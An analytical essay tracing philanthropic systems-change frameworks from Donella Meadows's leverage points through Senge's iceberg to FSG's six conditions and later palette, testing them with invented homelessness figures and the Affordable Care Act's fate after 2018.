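# Systems-change frameworks in philanthropy and their descent from Donella Meadows's leverage points

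## Leverage points and how foundations came to use them

Systems change, as foundations use the term, means changing the conditions that hold a social problem in place rather than serving the people the problem affects. A foundation that pays for a campaign to change eviction laws is attempting systems change, while one that pays for beds in a night shelter is providing a service. The idea comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a company, a city or an economy act on one another over time, and in particular from the American systems analyst Donella Meadows (1941–2001). In 1997 she published a ranked list of places to intervene in a system. Foundations and their consultants later turned her thinking into tools for choosing grants. The best known is a list of six conditions that the consultancy FSG published in 2018.

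These tools are meant to steer money towards the causes of problems. A foundation can also use them to rename grants it would have made anyway, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. AI safety funders face the same difficulty when they try to reduce structural risk, which arises from incentives, institutions and competition rather than from a single accident or misuse.

### A city's homeless population as a bathtub

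Systems analysts describe systems in terms of stocks and flows. The Donella Meadows Project's *Systems Thinking Resources* quotes Meadows's definition of a stock as a quantity of material or information that has built up over time. Flows fill or drain the stock. The usual illustration is a bathtub with a tap and a drain.

Suppose a city has 6,000 homeless people (all figures here are invented). That number is the stock. Each month 600 people lose their housing, which is the inflow, and one in ten homeless people finds a home, which makes an outflow of 600. The two flows match, so the stock stays at 6,000, although the people in it keep changing.

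Half of the 6,000 sleep in shelters and half outside. If a foundation pays for 1,000 more beds, a thousand people come indoors, which matters a great deal in winter. But people still lose housing and find homes at the same rates as before, so next year's count is still 6,000.

Suppose the money goes to rent arrears and tenants' lawyers instead, and the inflow drops from 600 to 480 people a month. In the first month 480 people arrive and 600 leave, so the count falls to 5,880. In the second month a tenth of those people, 588, leave and another 480 arrive, so the count falls to 5,772. After a year it is about 5,140. It settles at 4,800, where the tenth who leave each month equal the 480 who arrive.

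The fall slows down because of a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. When more people are homeless, more leave homelessness each month, which brings the number back down. As the number falls, fewer leave. This is a balancing (or negative) loop. A reinforcing (or positive) loop amplifies the first change. Suppose the city has a fixed number of caseworkers and a bad winter lengthens the queue for them, so that only 8 per cent of homeless people find a home each month. With the same inflow of 600, the number of homeless people now builds towards 7,500, which lengthens the queue further.

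Delays can also lead officials to cancel a programme that is working. An official who cut the inflow at New Year and checked the count after three months would find it down by about 5 per cent, though it would eventually fall by 20 per cent.

### Forrester's managers

Meadows learned this way of thinking from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer. In 1956 he began developing system dynamics, which uses computers to simulate stocks, flows and feedback. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) described how his group would go into a troubled company and ask people what policies they were following to fix its problems. The answers were honest and sensible. But when the group put those policies into a computer model, in many cases the policies themselves produced the falling sales or unstable employment that everyone blamed on outsiders.

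He then turned to cities, guided by a former mayor of Boston, and used a model to test four popular remedies for poor districts: jobs programmes, training, federal aid and low-cost housing. The results ranged from useless to harmful. In the model, low-cost housing draws poor people into a district faster than jobs appear, and it takes up land that employers could have used. The equivalent in the invented city above would be new shelter beds that draw in 50 extra people a month from neighbouring towns, which would raise the count to 6,500.

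Real beds or real housing may or may not have that effect. Forrester had not worked on cities before, and he based his models on how he thought the system worked rather than deriving them statistically from data over time. If a modeller assumes that housing attracts people more strongly than it helps them, the model will predict that housing does harm. Meadows later noted that city after city had torn down its big housing projects, as if this supported Forrester, but cities demolish housing for many reasons.

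Forrester's best-known story is about managers. He would work out a company's leverage point, a place where a small change can produce a large change in how the whole behaves, then visit the company and discover that "everyone is pushing it in the wrong direction". Meadows told the story in her 1997 article in the magazine *Whole Earth*, and *Nonprofit Quarterly*, a magazine for people who run charities, reprinted the article in 2015. *Leverage Points*, a chapter of her posthumous book *Thinking in Systems* (2008), instead describes the "average manager", who guesses very accurately where the leverage point is but still tends to push it the wrong way.

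In his own paper, Forrester is less flattering. He writes that the sensitive points are few and "not where most people expect", and that people who do find one will probably push it the wrong way. A list of leverage points adds little if managers already know where the levers are, though it may help them look if they don't. It doesn't show which way to push, which Forrester got from his models.

### Twelve places to intervene

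Meadows first wrote the list out of irritation, at a meeting about the new global trade rules. She thought the people in the room had no idea how the system they were inventing would behave, so she went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene in a system, from weakest to strongest. In the printed article she added a tenth and numbered it zero. In the 1999 version she gave buffers and delays their own places, which brought the total to twelve, and renumbered the rest.

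| 1999 rank | 1997 rank | Place | What it means, with Meadows's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | Numbers | Taxes, subsidies, standards, the minimum wage |
| 11 | part of 8 | Buffers | Stocks that are large relative to their flows, and so steady: a lake compared with a river |
| 10 | 8 | Physical structure | Hungary's roads, which sent cross-country traffic through central Budapest |
| 9 | part of 9 | Delays | Power plants take years to build, so supply overshoots and undershoots demand |
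| 8 | 7 | Balancing loops | A thermostat; antitrust law, which protects the corrective power of prices |
| 7 | 6 | Reinforcing loops | Epidemics, compound interest, soil erosion; slowing the growth usually beats strengthening the brakes |
| 6 | 5 | Information flows | Making factories publish their emissions |
| 5 | 4 | Rules | Constitutions, laws, incentives, and who has the power to write them |
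| 4 | 3 | Self-organisation | The ability of a system to build new structures, as in evolution or technical advance |
| 3 | 2 | Goals | Ronald Reagan's redefinition of what government was for |
| 2 | 1 | Paradigm | Shared assumptions from which the goals and rules come, such as "growth is good" |
| 1 | 0 | Transcending paradigms | Holding every worldview, including one's own, as partial |

In a city with homelessness, the count of shelter beds belongs to Meadows's category of numbers. Publishing every landlord's evictions would create an information flow, a ban on winter evictions would be a rule, and the belief that homelessness is a personal failing is part of the paradigm. Meadows thought that perhaps 95 per cent of attention goes to numbers and that they offer little leverage.

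Meadows hedged these claims more than most of her later readers do. She wrote that the list was "not a recipe for finding leverage points" but an invitation to think more broadly. She called its order "slithery" and said every item has exceptions. Numbers, for example, become powerful when they set off something higher on the list, as birth rates and interest rates do. More than a decade later, the book chapter still called the list a work in progress.

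### What the ranking rests on

Meadows based her list of leverage points on decades of modelling by herself and colleagues, and she illustrated each point with cases. In one of the better cases, the US government made factories report their hazardous air pollutants publicly in 1986, and by 1990 emissions had fallen 40 per cent without fines or limits. But she gave no comparison with what would have happened to emissions without the rule. Her other main example, which she introduced with the words "the story goes", was of otherwise identical houses that used 30 per cent less electricity when the meter was in the front hall.

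The order of her list is also odd. She ranked buffers and delays low partly because people can seldom change them, and would otherwise have ranked delays high. Yet she put paradigms near the top while conceding that societies resist a change of paradigm more than any other change. She replied that nothing about a change of mind is physical, expensive or even slow, and that it can happen in one person in a millisecond, but this doesn't address the resistance of whole societies.

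The weakness for a foundation is that the value of a grant depends on how much would change if it worked and on the chance that it works, and neither number can be read from a place on the list. Suppose that changing a city's beliefs about homelessness would cut the number of homeless people by 3,000, and that a grant has a 1 per cent chance of changing them. The expected reduction is 30 people. A rent-arrears programme with an 80 per cent chance of cutting the number by 1,200 has an expected reduction of 960. Other guesses would reverse the result.

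A proper test of the order would compare many interventions at different ranks in similar systems and check whether the higher ones did more. The Systems Thinking Alliance's *Transforming Systems with Leverage Points* reports that critics fault the framework for lacking such empirical evidence. *Controlling complex policy problems* (Schoenenberger and Tanase, 2017) describes a narrower test, using Forrester's world model, which links population, industry, resources, pollution and food. Schoenenberger and Tanase ranked the model's variables by their importance for controlling the whole, then ran the model and found that high-ranked variables moved it significantly more than low-ranked ones. Leverage therefore exists, at least inside a model, but they ranked only single variables, which leaves open whether changing a system's rules does more than changing its numbers, or changing its goals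 does more than changing its rules. They also found that steering the model to any chosen state requires control of 53 per cent of its variables, though a funder who wants one improvement needs far less than full control.

Later research still often treats the order as settled. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* (2018) describes changes at the lower, "shallow" points as "relatively ineffective", a view it takes from Meadows. In a 2025 study of health in vocational schools, *Process evaluation of a participatory systems approach to promote health and well-being*, participants mostly proposed changes to events and structures and seldom to goals and beliefs. The study treats this as a concern, on the grounds that goals and beliefs have the greatest potential for change. It therefore judges the ideas by their place in the ranking, before any measurement of their effects.

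### From the management shelf to the foundation

Most people outside the modelling world met these ideas through a business book, *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), by Peter Senge, also of MIT. It has sold more than a million copies, according to *Peter Senge and the learning organization*. The fifth discipline is systems thinking, and its "bottom line", as James Martin's summary of the book quotes it, is leverage, meaning that small changes can produce big results, though the places where they do are often the least obvious. Senge also gave managers the term "mental models" for deeply held assumptions that shape what people notice and do. NYU Stern's *Notes from The Fifth Discipline* sets out his three ways to explain a crisis, which are by the event that set it off, by the longer pattern it belongs to, or, most rarely and most powerfully, by the structure that causes the pattern.

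The iceberg is a drawing of those levels. *Haptical Recording Experience* points out that the term does not appear in Senge's 1990 book, although the book's argument leads to it. By 2008, Senge, Smith and colleagues had published a "System-thinking Iceberg" in *The necessary revolution*. It has four levels, with events at the tip, then patterns, then structures, and mental models at the bottom. For the homeless city, the event might be a man freezing to death in a doorway. The pattern is a homeless count that has risen for ten years. The structure is a set of flows in which evictions exceed new leases, and the mental model is the belief that people on the street chose to be there.

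The iceberg is a good teaching picture, but it leaves out the steps that test whether a group has the system's structure right. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Methodology* lays out the full procedure: draw the loops, build a simulation, compare it with history, then vary the numbers to see which ones matter. It also observes that drawing the loops is the phase people use most. An iceberg doesn't require even loops, and a group can fill one in on a whiteboard in an afternoon.

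The wording that foundations now use to define systems change came from Canada. MaRS's *The future of SiG* recounts that around 2007 the leaders of the J.W. McConnell Family Foundation were frustrated because proven projects that they and others had funded could not grow against the resistance of too many entrenched systems. The foundation joined with the University of Waterloo, the Toronto innovation centre MaRS and the PLAN Institute, a social enterprise, to form Social Innovation Generation (SiG), which closed after ten years. SiG defined systems change as "shifting the conditions that are holding the problem in place".

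Other publications took up the phrase. FSG's *The Water of Systems Change*, the 2018 paper co-written by Senge that introduced the six conditions, quotes it and offers foundations a way to identify the conditions. *What is Systems Change*, a self-assessment tool for funders, combines Meadows's definition of a system with the Canadians' definition of systems change. *Confused about what systems change is?*, by the British charity consultancy NPC, acknowledges that the term "systems change" can feel confusing or even unhelpful, then defines it in nearly the same words as the Canadians.

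Meadows's leverage points belonged to a system whose behaviour over time one could in principle simulate. The shift to "conditions" dropped that requirement, since a condition need not involve a stock, a flow or a delay. A shortage of flats, a by-law, hostility between two agencies and a public attitude all qualify, and so does most of what a foundation already pays for.

### Telling a changed decision from a new label

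In a typical foundation, the board sets the fields and the budgets. The programme officer in charge of each field writes a strategy, looks for organisations that fit it, reads their plans and accounts, and recommends grants for the board or the president to approve. The grant agreement sets the amount, the length, what the recipient may spend the money on and what it has to report. When the grant runs out, the officer recommends whether to renew it. US law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, so money that doesn't go to one grant usually goes to another.

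A framework can change five things about a foundation's grantmaking: who receives money, for what purpose, on what terms, which measures the foundation uses to judge the work, and when funding ends. A foundation that adopts the language of systems change without changing what it would have decided on any of these has only relabelled its grants.

A foundation in the invented city gives a shelter charity $1 million a year. After a retreat, its staff describe the next grant as shifting the conditions that hold homelessness in place. This is relabelling, however sincere, if the same charity runs the same beds on the same one-year grant and reports the same nights of shelter. Suppose instead that half the money goes to tenants' lawyers as a five-year unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. If the foundation also tracks how many people lose their housing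 each month, and commits in writing beforehand to stop if the figure has not moved by the third year, all five have changed. The framework may still not be the cause, since a new president might have wanted to fund lawyers anyway. Checking that requires the earlier grant lists or accounts from people who were present when the decision was made.

Whether the grant improved results is a separate question, which depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the inflow falls from 600 to 480 a month, which lowers the homeless count by 1,200, to 4,800. Suppose also that rents eased across the region, and that similar cities without the lawyers saw falls that would have brought this city's inflow to 500. The count would then have settled at 5,000 without the grant. The lawyers therefore account for 200 fewer homeless people, which may still be worth the money but is a sixth of the 1,200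 the foundation will be tempted to report.

Often there is no similar city for comparison. A campaign to change one state's law happens only once, usually with several funders and a few politicians pushing for the same change. The remaining evidence is weaker: whether the timing fits, what the officials who made the decision say persuaded them, and whether the law was already likely to pass before the first grant was paid.

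## The six conditions of systems change

In June 2018 FSG, a non-profit consultancy that advises foundations, companies and governments, published a short paper on how to find the conditions that hold a problem in place. John Kania and Mark Kramer, both managing directors of the firm, wrote it with Peter Senge. "The Water of Systems Change" opens with the old joke about a fish that doesn't know what water is. The water stands for everything that surrounds a grant, such as laws, markets, incentives and social norms. FSG observed that foundations had paid for many excellent programmes but had rarely reached their goals for lasting change, because these surrounding conditions stayed the same.

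### A triangle on its point

The paper arranges six conditions in an inverted triangle. The wide top row holds three conditions that the authors call explicit. Policies are the rules, regulations and priorities that guide what people and organisations do. Practices are what institutions do in the name of social progress, along with their procedures and informal habits. Resource flows are how money, people, knowledge, information and infrastructure are distributed.

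In the invented city with 6,000 homeless people, a by-law that lets landlords refuse housing vouchers is a policy. The shelter staff's habit of sending people to another shelter and never to a letting agent is a practice. The split of the city's budget between beds and caseworkers is a resource flow.

The middle row, which *The Water of Systems Change* calls semi-explicit, holds two conditions. The first, relationships and connections, is how well people in the system communicate, especially people with different histories and viewpoints. The second, power dynamics, is who makes the decisions and who has influence, whether or not they hold office. In the city, the housing and health departments may never speak to each other, and the housing board may have six landlords and no tenants.

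*The Water of Systems Change* places mental models alone at the bottom point of its inverted triangle and calls them implicit. Many of the city's landlords believe that a formerly homeless tenant will wreck the flat. They may never say so, and some may not know that they think it.

Kania, Kramer and Senge labeled the top row of their diagram "structural change" and the bottom point "transformative change". They also apply all six conditions to the foundation itself. They argue that a foundation can't support work that conflicts with its own mental models, and that it often sets deadlines to suit its board's calendar rather than the pace of the problem.

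### Where the list came from

A footnote credits several sources, including the iceberg drawing and Meadows's writing, with her 1999 list. The six conditions most resemble another credited source, the ABLe Change Framework, a method for community projects by two researchers at Michigan State University. In *Promoting Systems Change Using the ABLe Change Framework*, Foster-Fishman and Watson (2014) ask a community to examine its mindsets, components, connections, regulations, resources and power. In *The Foundation Review*, they write of "policies and practices, power dynamics, network exchanges, and resource access", which is even closer to FSG's wording.

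FSG split the regulations in two and left out the components, which are the number, quality and location of a community's services. Its definition of practices still includes traces of them. The omission makes sense in a paper meant to draw funders' attention beyond programmes, but a shortage of decent services can also hold a problem in place.

The Michigan handout doesn't group the six conditions into levels. It calls mindsets one of the most powerful levers but doesn't rank the others. FSG's levels come from the iceberg model and from Meadows. Simon Fraser University's *Six Conditions of Systems Change* identifies the ideas that carried over, namely that some levels are visible and others hidden, and that deeply held beliefs are key drivers. Little else from Meadows carried over. The matches in this table are judgements, since FSG's paper doesn't compare the lists.

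| Meadows's rank | Place | Nearest of the six conditions | FSG's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | Policies (a tax rate) or resource flows (a budget) | Explicit |
| 11 | Buffers | None | |
| 10 | Physical structure | Resource flows, which include infrastructure | Explicit |
| 9 | Delays | None | |
| 8 | Balancing loops | None | |
| 7 | Reinforcing loops | None | |
| 6 | Information flows | Resource flows | Explicit |
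| 5 | Rules | Policies; power dynamics for the question of who writes them | Explicit; semi-explicit |
| 4 | Self-organisation | None | |
| 3 | Goals | None, though "priorities" appears in the definition of policies | |
| 2 | Paradigm | Mental models | Implicit |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | None, though FSG asks funders to question their own mental models | |

Relationships, one of FSG's six conditions, has no counterpart among Meadows's twelve leverage points, but some readers treat the two lists as nearly equivalent. *Applying systems thinking to knowledge mobilisation in public health*, for example, draws on both FSG's paper and an adaptation of Meadows for a single set of six "leverage points", starting with paradigm.

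### What a funder loses

Buffers, delays and the two kinds of feedback loop are the parts of Meadows's list that explain how a system behaves over time. Without them, two different kinds of shortage can look alike. Suppose a group in the city lists "too few caseworkers" and "too few winter coats" under resource flows. The caseworker shortage reinforces itself as the queue for caseworkers grows, while the coat shortage leaves people cold but doesn't add to the number of homeless people. A funder who wants that number to fall needs to know the difference, but the framework puts both shortages in the same category.

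FSG writes that the conditions interact, and the paper describes a reinforcing loop in which powerful people shape what the public believes and those beliefs then protect their power. But the triangle has no place to record a loop or a delay. A group that writes "eviction law" under policies, for example, isn't prompted to ask how many years a new law would take to affect the count.

The omission of goals is stranger, because Meadows ranked them third. If the city pays shelters for each occupied bed, the shelter system will tend to keep its beds full, whatever its managers want. A group might list this under policies, resource flows or practices. It might also miss it, because none of the six headings covers what the system is set up to achieve.

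FSG kept rules in its framework but ranked them much lower than Meadows did. She placed them fifth, seven places above numbers. In FSG's triangle, a ban on refusing vouchers and a $20 increase in the value of a voucher both sit in the top row, the farthest from the word "transformative". FSG also grouped information with money under "resource flows". Meadows would have placed publishing every landlord's eviction record, which might cost the city very little, six ranks above a bigger shelter budget.

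FSG could still be right, since nobody has properly tested Meadows's ranking. But citing her supports the triangle less than the footnote suggests, because FSG kept her view that beliefs are powerful and discarded most of the leverage points she ranked between beliefs and budgets.

### Do minds have to change first?

Kania, Kramer and Senge state their central claim more strongly in some places than in others. The mildest version, in a margin, is that changes are "more likely to be sustained" when people work at all three levels. In the main text, they write that changes in the top row are "unlikely to be sustained" without work on the other two. A few pages later, they write that unless funders and grantees learn to work on mental models, changes elsewhere will "at best, be temporary or incomplete".

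The mild version is hard to dispute, but the version that spread is the last one, which is close to a universal law. FSG's *Change Your Mind Before You Change the System*, a later post written after discussions with partners of the foundation Porticus, calls shifting mental models "a prerequisite" for systems change. New Profit, which ran a webinar on the subject with FSG, describes them as the most transformative of the six conditions. The Tamarack Institute's *swimming in the deep end*, which interprets the paper for people who work on community change, says transformation happens only when a large number of people adopt a new narrative about the system.

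A footnote in the 2018 paper makes the much more careful claim that mental models are "not necessarily 'more causative'" than other conditions, although people are much less likely to shift a policy, for example, without shifting the assumptions around it. It adds that changes in the other conditions are the only reliable evidence that mental models have changed, because people don't always act on the assumptions they say they hold.

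That last point is sensible, but it makes the central claim very hard to test. Suppose the city bans landlords from refusing vouchers. If the ban is still in force ten years later, a believer in the triangle can cite its survival as evidence that landlords' mental models shifted. If the council repeals it after two years, the believer can conclude that the mental models hadn't shifted. The word "incomplete" makes the claim even harder to test, since hardly any social reform is complete.

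Researchers could avoid this circularity by measuring beliefs separately, before they know whether the policy will last. They could send landlords in thirty cities enquiries that are identical except that half mention a voucher, and record how many of each kind get a reply. They could then see whether bans last longer in cities where landlords were less hostile at the start, and whether hostility falls after a ban. A fall in hostility would matter as much as the first result, because it would mean that a law can change beliefs.

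FSG's paper has nothing of this kind. Its evidence is a set of stories, such as that of the Affordable Care Act, which it describes as at risk because supporters hadn't changed the public's beliefs. The paper also argues that constant fluctuation in a system makes it impossible to determine cause and effect in the traditional way. If so, this is as much a problem for the paper's claim about mental models as for the evaluation of a grant.

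Two of the stories fit the claim badly. In FSG's account of same-sex marriage, activists first argued for equal rights but failed to connect with most people. They then presented marriage as a matter of love, which matched "a widely accepted mental model" that couples who love each other should be free to marry. By this account, they won by using a belief that people already held. One could reply that people's view of gay couples still changed, but by that standard almost any successful argument changes mental models.

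The other story concerns Confederate monuments, most of which went up between the 1890s and the 1950s, during segregation. The people in power who erected them presented them as symbols of virtue and sacrifice, and that view became the predominant mental model for many Americans. In this story, power and public money came first, and the beliefs that followed lasted for generations.

### Hidden is one thing and powerful another

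According to FSG's footnote, the triangle's single vertical axis shows both how visible the conditions are and how far they can transform a system. The paper gives no reason why power should increase as visibility falls, and it doesn't always. A constitution is public and shapes nearly everything a government does, whereas a clerk's private dislike of a form is hidden and may delay only a few applications.

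*The Water of Systems Change* contains a good reply, though not in one place. The conditions interact, so one bad condition can spoil the effect of several good ones. Funders habitually neglect the hidden conditions, so the bad one is often among them.

Invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Of every 1,000 homeless people in a city, 90 per cent qualify for a voucher. The city can fund vouchers for 80 per cent of those who qualify, and 10 per cent of the people with vouchers find a landlord who will accept them, so 72 people are housed. Raising funding to cover 90 per cent would increase that number to 81. Keeping funding at 80 per cent but doubling the share of voucher holders who find a landlord would increase it to 144. A foundation that looked only at budgets would miss the better opportunity.

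Wrong beliefs can also misdirect funders' own money. The Porticus post includes an example from the SELCO Foundation, which works on access to sustainable energy. FSG reports that investors often assume customers are too poor to buy the products. According to SELCO, customers have tried the products and found them inadequate. As long as investors believe poverty is the obstacle, they keep funding products that few people want.

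The charge of neglect also has some support. The 2018 paper says that foundations have long worked on policies, practices and resources, but that only "a handful" of leading ones had begun to work on narratives. FSG's later report, *Implementing Systems Change*, says that many funders end up "patching the system" because their boards want clear metrics and their programme timelines call for quick wins.

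This is a much better argument than the drawing, but it supports a different rule: look for the condition that blocks the others. If two of the voucher figures were swapped, so that the city could fund only 10 per cent of the people who qualify but 80 per cent of voucher holders found a landlord, the same arithmetic would favour more funding. Even when a belief is the obstacle, changing it may not be the best solution. A ban on refusing vouchers, if the city enforced it, could get more tenants into flats without changing landlords' beliefs.

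Neglect also wears off. If mental models deserve attention because few funders work on them, the case weakens with each funder who starts.

### Four hours with the exercise

FSG promised funders "an actionable model" in *New Article*, the post that launched the paper. Funders were to apply the model through a group exercise, which FSG tested with several clients and at a conference in New York. *The Water of Systems Change Action Learning Exercise* calls for three to four hours, as many different viewpoints as possible and perhaps a facilitator.

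Suppose a foundation in the city runs it with a landlord, a shelter manager, a tenant and a council official. The foundation has $500,000 and two proposals. One is from lawyers who want to win and enforce a ban on refusing vouchers. The other is from a charity that wants to run a campaign in which landlords meet tenants who used to be homeless.

In the outward-looking Part I, the group names its issue (Question 1) and says what it hopes to see in five years (Question 2). The group writes "3,000 homeless people instead of 6,000". FSG advises here that improvements on the scale of the problem will probably take "something more than expanding an individual program". That may well be right, but the advice comes before anyone has compared the options, and it biases the group against the simplest one, which is to find something that works and pay for more of it.

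Question 3 asks what is holding the problem in place and provides a sheet with a row for each condition. FSG's example, about schools, lists disciplinary rules under policies and, under mental models, teachers' assumption that certain students can't learn. The city's group writes down obstacles such as the by-law on vouchers, departments that don't talk to each other, and landlords' fears. FSG's sheet has a column only for hindrances, whereas Foster-Fishman and Watson's worksheet has a second column for things that already help. A good rent-arrears programme that is short of money may therefore never be recorded on FSG's sheet.

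Question 4 asks for strategies and for the people who would need to take part. The lawyers go in the policies row and the campaign goes in the mental models row. If the foundation can afford only one, the exercise doesn't help it choose, because the sheet has no column for cost, likely effect on the count, chance of success or what other funders are doing. Anyone who decides by position in the triangle will pick the campaign.

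The group could roughly compare the two options in a few more minutes. In the original voucher figures, 720 of every 1,000 homeless people hold a funded voucher, so each extra percentage point of willing landlords houses about seven more people. Suppose the group guesses that the ban has a 40 per cent chance of adding 20 points, and the campaign a 60 per cent chance of adding 5. On average, pursuing the ban would then house about 58 more people, and the campaign about 22. The guesses could be badly wrong, but stating them would let the landlord and the official debate them.

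In Part II, participants consider how far they and their organisations have contributed to the conditions holding the problem in place (Question 5) and what they could do about it (Question 6). FSG's examples for foundations include grant cycles that don't match the pace of change, application processes that favour certain organisations, and too little money for learning and evaluation.

This half comes closer to changing a funding decision, because a foundation that acts on those examples will change its grant terms or the kind of organisation it funds. FSG's *New Resource*, which introduced the exercise, warns users that they may be tempted to skip this half.

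By now the group has filled in four sheets of six rows, spending at most ten minutes on each row. In Part III, FSG reasonably tells them that they are "operating with hypotheses" and should research the most important ones, but it doesn't explain how to judge which those are. It advises a foundation that already has a strategy to ask what it might add. It doesn't suggest asking what to drop, although a foundation with a fixed budget can't add much without dropping something. The group finishes the exercise without having chosen between the lawyers and the campaign.

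FSG acknowledges this in its introductory post, which describes the tool as "not intended to provide prescriptive answers". The post adds that people who have used it found it helpful to think about the full range of ways a system needs to shift. That is a benefit, since a foundation can't fund an idea that nobody involved has thought of. Staff who had only ever thought about beds, for example, might find an afternoon with a landlord very useful.

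Other tools go somewhat further. For Foster-Fishman and Watson, a strategy is powerful if it directly targets a root cause, promotes change in several settings and will probably set off a chain reaction. A group still has to guess whether a strategy meets these criteria, but it can use them to compare two proposals. FSG's own paper mentions a funder that worked with grantees to map who held power over children's diets. The map led to a campaign to make a school board change its lunch supplier, and thousands of children got better lunches. The map could guide action because it identified a particular decision and the people who could make it.

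Researchers have noticed the same limit in systems-change frameworks generally. *A systems change framework for evaluating academic equity and inclusion* applies one to a graduate programme and calls it a "descriptive set" of categories of influence. *A recipe for systems change*, on services for homeless people, quotes the evaluator Julia Coffman's complaint that such concepts have in practice been used more to describe systems than to state assumptions and ways to test them.

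### From six conditions to ten approaches

FSG's latest guide starts from the other end, with what a foundation can do. Ridgway and Cain (2026), in *The Funder's Palette*, describe ten approaches:

- strengthening organisations
- developing leaders
- generating knowledge
- shifting narratives
- amplifying community power
- cultivating collaboration
- organising other funders
- shaping markets
- advocating for policy change
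- "being the change", which covers how a foundation listens and uses its own power

The guide builds on interviews from 2017 and adds conversations with more than 20 foundation leaders. FSG puts the total at over 125 interviews.

A wheel has replaced the triangle. Its rim shows three aims. One combines mental models, power dynamics and relationships, all carried over from the triangle. The others are to change public and private actions and investments, and to increase the quality and reach of programmes and services. No approach ranks above another, and shifting narratives is now one of ten. Ridgway and Cain call the set a palette and "not a checklist", and they advise funders to use more than one approach but not all ten.

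This is more practical for a programme officer than the triangle. Each approach comes with tactics, many of which are decisions about grants, such as making larger and longer unrestricted grants, opening applications to anyone or cutting reporting requirements. The guide also suggests that a funder ask "What is most needed given the work of others on this issue?" That question comes closer to the counterfactual (what would happen without the grant) than anything in the 2018 exercise.

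But the palette also makes it easier to relabel existing work as systems change. The first tactic under the first approach is "Fund programs", and the example is a health clinic or a mobile van. FSG had left such services out in 2018, but paying for them now counts as an approach to systems change. A foundation that has funded the same clinic for twenty years could conclude from the guide that it was already changing systems.

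The evidence is again a set of success stories. Ridgway and Cain asked colleagues and partners for the most inspiring recent examples, which is a good way to collect ideas but shows little about how often they work. In one example, from India, FSG itself helped the Children's Investment Fund Foundation persuade companies to hire more women. The guide credits the project with helping about 150,000 women into jobs and with "contributing to" a rise in women's participation in the workforce from 27 to 33 per cent. India has more than 400 million women of working age, so a six-point rise is at least 24 million women, and the project's share of that would be well under 1 per cent.

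The fullest and most persuasive example is Fair Futures, a standard model for coaching young people in foster care in New York. Some of the city's foster care agencies had achieved high-school graduation rates near 90 per cent, while results across the city varied widely. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation and its partners concluded that individual coaching explained the high rates, especially when it continued to the age of 26. They paid to develop the model, backed a coalition of more than 100 organisations and supported young people who lobbied for public money. The city now spends $53 million a year to coach over 4,700 young people. Graduation rates for foster youth rose from 25 to 50 per cent, and an evaluation by Chapin Hall at the University of Chicago found that the coaching had a statistically significant effect on graduation.

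Ridgway and Cain find all ten approaches in the case. A simpler description is that the funders found a programme that worked, then used a coalition and lobbying to get the government to pay for it everywhere. This is close to the option that Question 2 of the 2018 exercise steers people away from. The funders had done nearly all of this before the palette came out, so the case can't show that a funder who uses the palette will choose better grants.

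## What became of the framework's own examples

Kania, Kramer and Senge illustrated the six conditions with cases that were still unfolding in June 2018. They used the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans, as a warning against neglecting people's beliefs. They presented Los Angeles as a success, where a foundation brought city and county officials together and large sums of public money for homeless people followed. Both accounts can now be compared with several more years of events.

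### The Affordable Care Act after 2018

The law widened coverage mainly by subsidising private plans sold on public marketplaces and by paying states to open Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to many more adults. In July 2017 Republicans tried to repeal much of it, but their last bill fell one vote short in the Senate.

A year later, FSG credited that escape to health advocates who had rallied behind the law. But the law's supporters had never persuaded the public that uninsured people deserve care, so FSG warned that the law's achievements "remain at risk" unless mental models shifted among "a critical mass of lawmakers, corporate leaders, and the general public".

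KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024), which the health research group keeps up to date, shows that approval of the law rose after the attempts to repeal it. More people have liked the law than disliked it ever since, and 58 per cent liked it in early 2026.

Enrolment grew much faster. Just under 12 million people signed up for marketplace plans for 2018. Congress enlarged the subsidies in 2021 and a year later extended them to the end of 2025. By then more than 24 million people had marketplace plans and almost 22 million of them received the subsidies, according to *KFF poll spells trouble for the GOP, disaster for working families*, a release from Protect Our Care, which campaigns for the law.

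In 2025 a Republican Congress passed major changes to Medicaid, including a work requirement for many of the adults whom the 2010 law had made eligible. KFF (2026) reports that forecasters expect the changes to reduce federal spending and leave more people uninsured. Congress also let the enlarged subsidies lapse on 1 January 2026, after a dispute over them contributed to the longest government shutdown in US history.

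ThinkAdvisor's *Americans Are More Worried About Health Care Costs Than Gas or Groceries* (2026) gives an estimate that 7.3 million people will lose marketplace coverage this year as a result. Senior Voice Alaska's *About 1 in 10 ACA health-care plan enrollees go uninsured* (2026) reports that when KFF went back to people it had surveyed in 2025, about one in ten had become uninsured. Half of those who had kept marketplace coverage said their health costs were "a lot higher".

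### A warning that could hardly fail

The loss of some of the law's gains does little to vindicate FSG's warning that they were at risk. The warning gave no date, no probability and no threshold for how much loss would count, so repeal would have confirmed it but the law's survival couldn't have refuted it. Even if Congress had renewed the subsidies, the law would still have been at risk in 2026.

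If public approval is a fair measure of the public's mental model, the evidence counts against FSG. The law survived efforts to repeal it when the country was more evenly split, and it lost funding after it had become more popular. Congress let the subsidies lapse even though 78 per cent of adults, including 59 per cent of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend them before the shutdown, according to SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll*.

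A defender of the triangle can fairly reply that wanting a subsidy to continue is shallower than believing that everyone deserves care, and that FSG had named lawmakers as well as the public. But if the lawmakers' beliefs are the ones that count, the explanation is only that Republicans in Congress cut a law they had always opposed.

Beliefs also seem to have shifted somewhat in response to the fight. SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2025) found that support for the subsidies had slipped to half of Republicans by early November 2025, the sixth week of the shutdown. KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* reports that Republicans and Democrats tend to change their view of the law around major events involving it.

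The subsidies' end date explains their fate at least as well as beliefs do. In 2017 opponents had to pass a bill to get their way. In 2025 the subsidies were due to expire, so their supporters had to pass a bill to keep them, while opponents only had to wait. The end date is a policy, which FSG puts in the top row of the triangle. It doesn't explain the Medicaid changes, because opponents needed a majority for those and got one.

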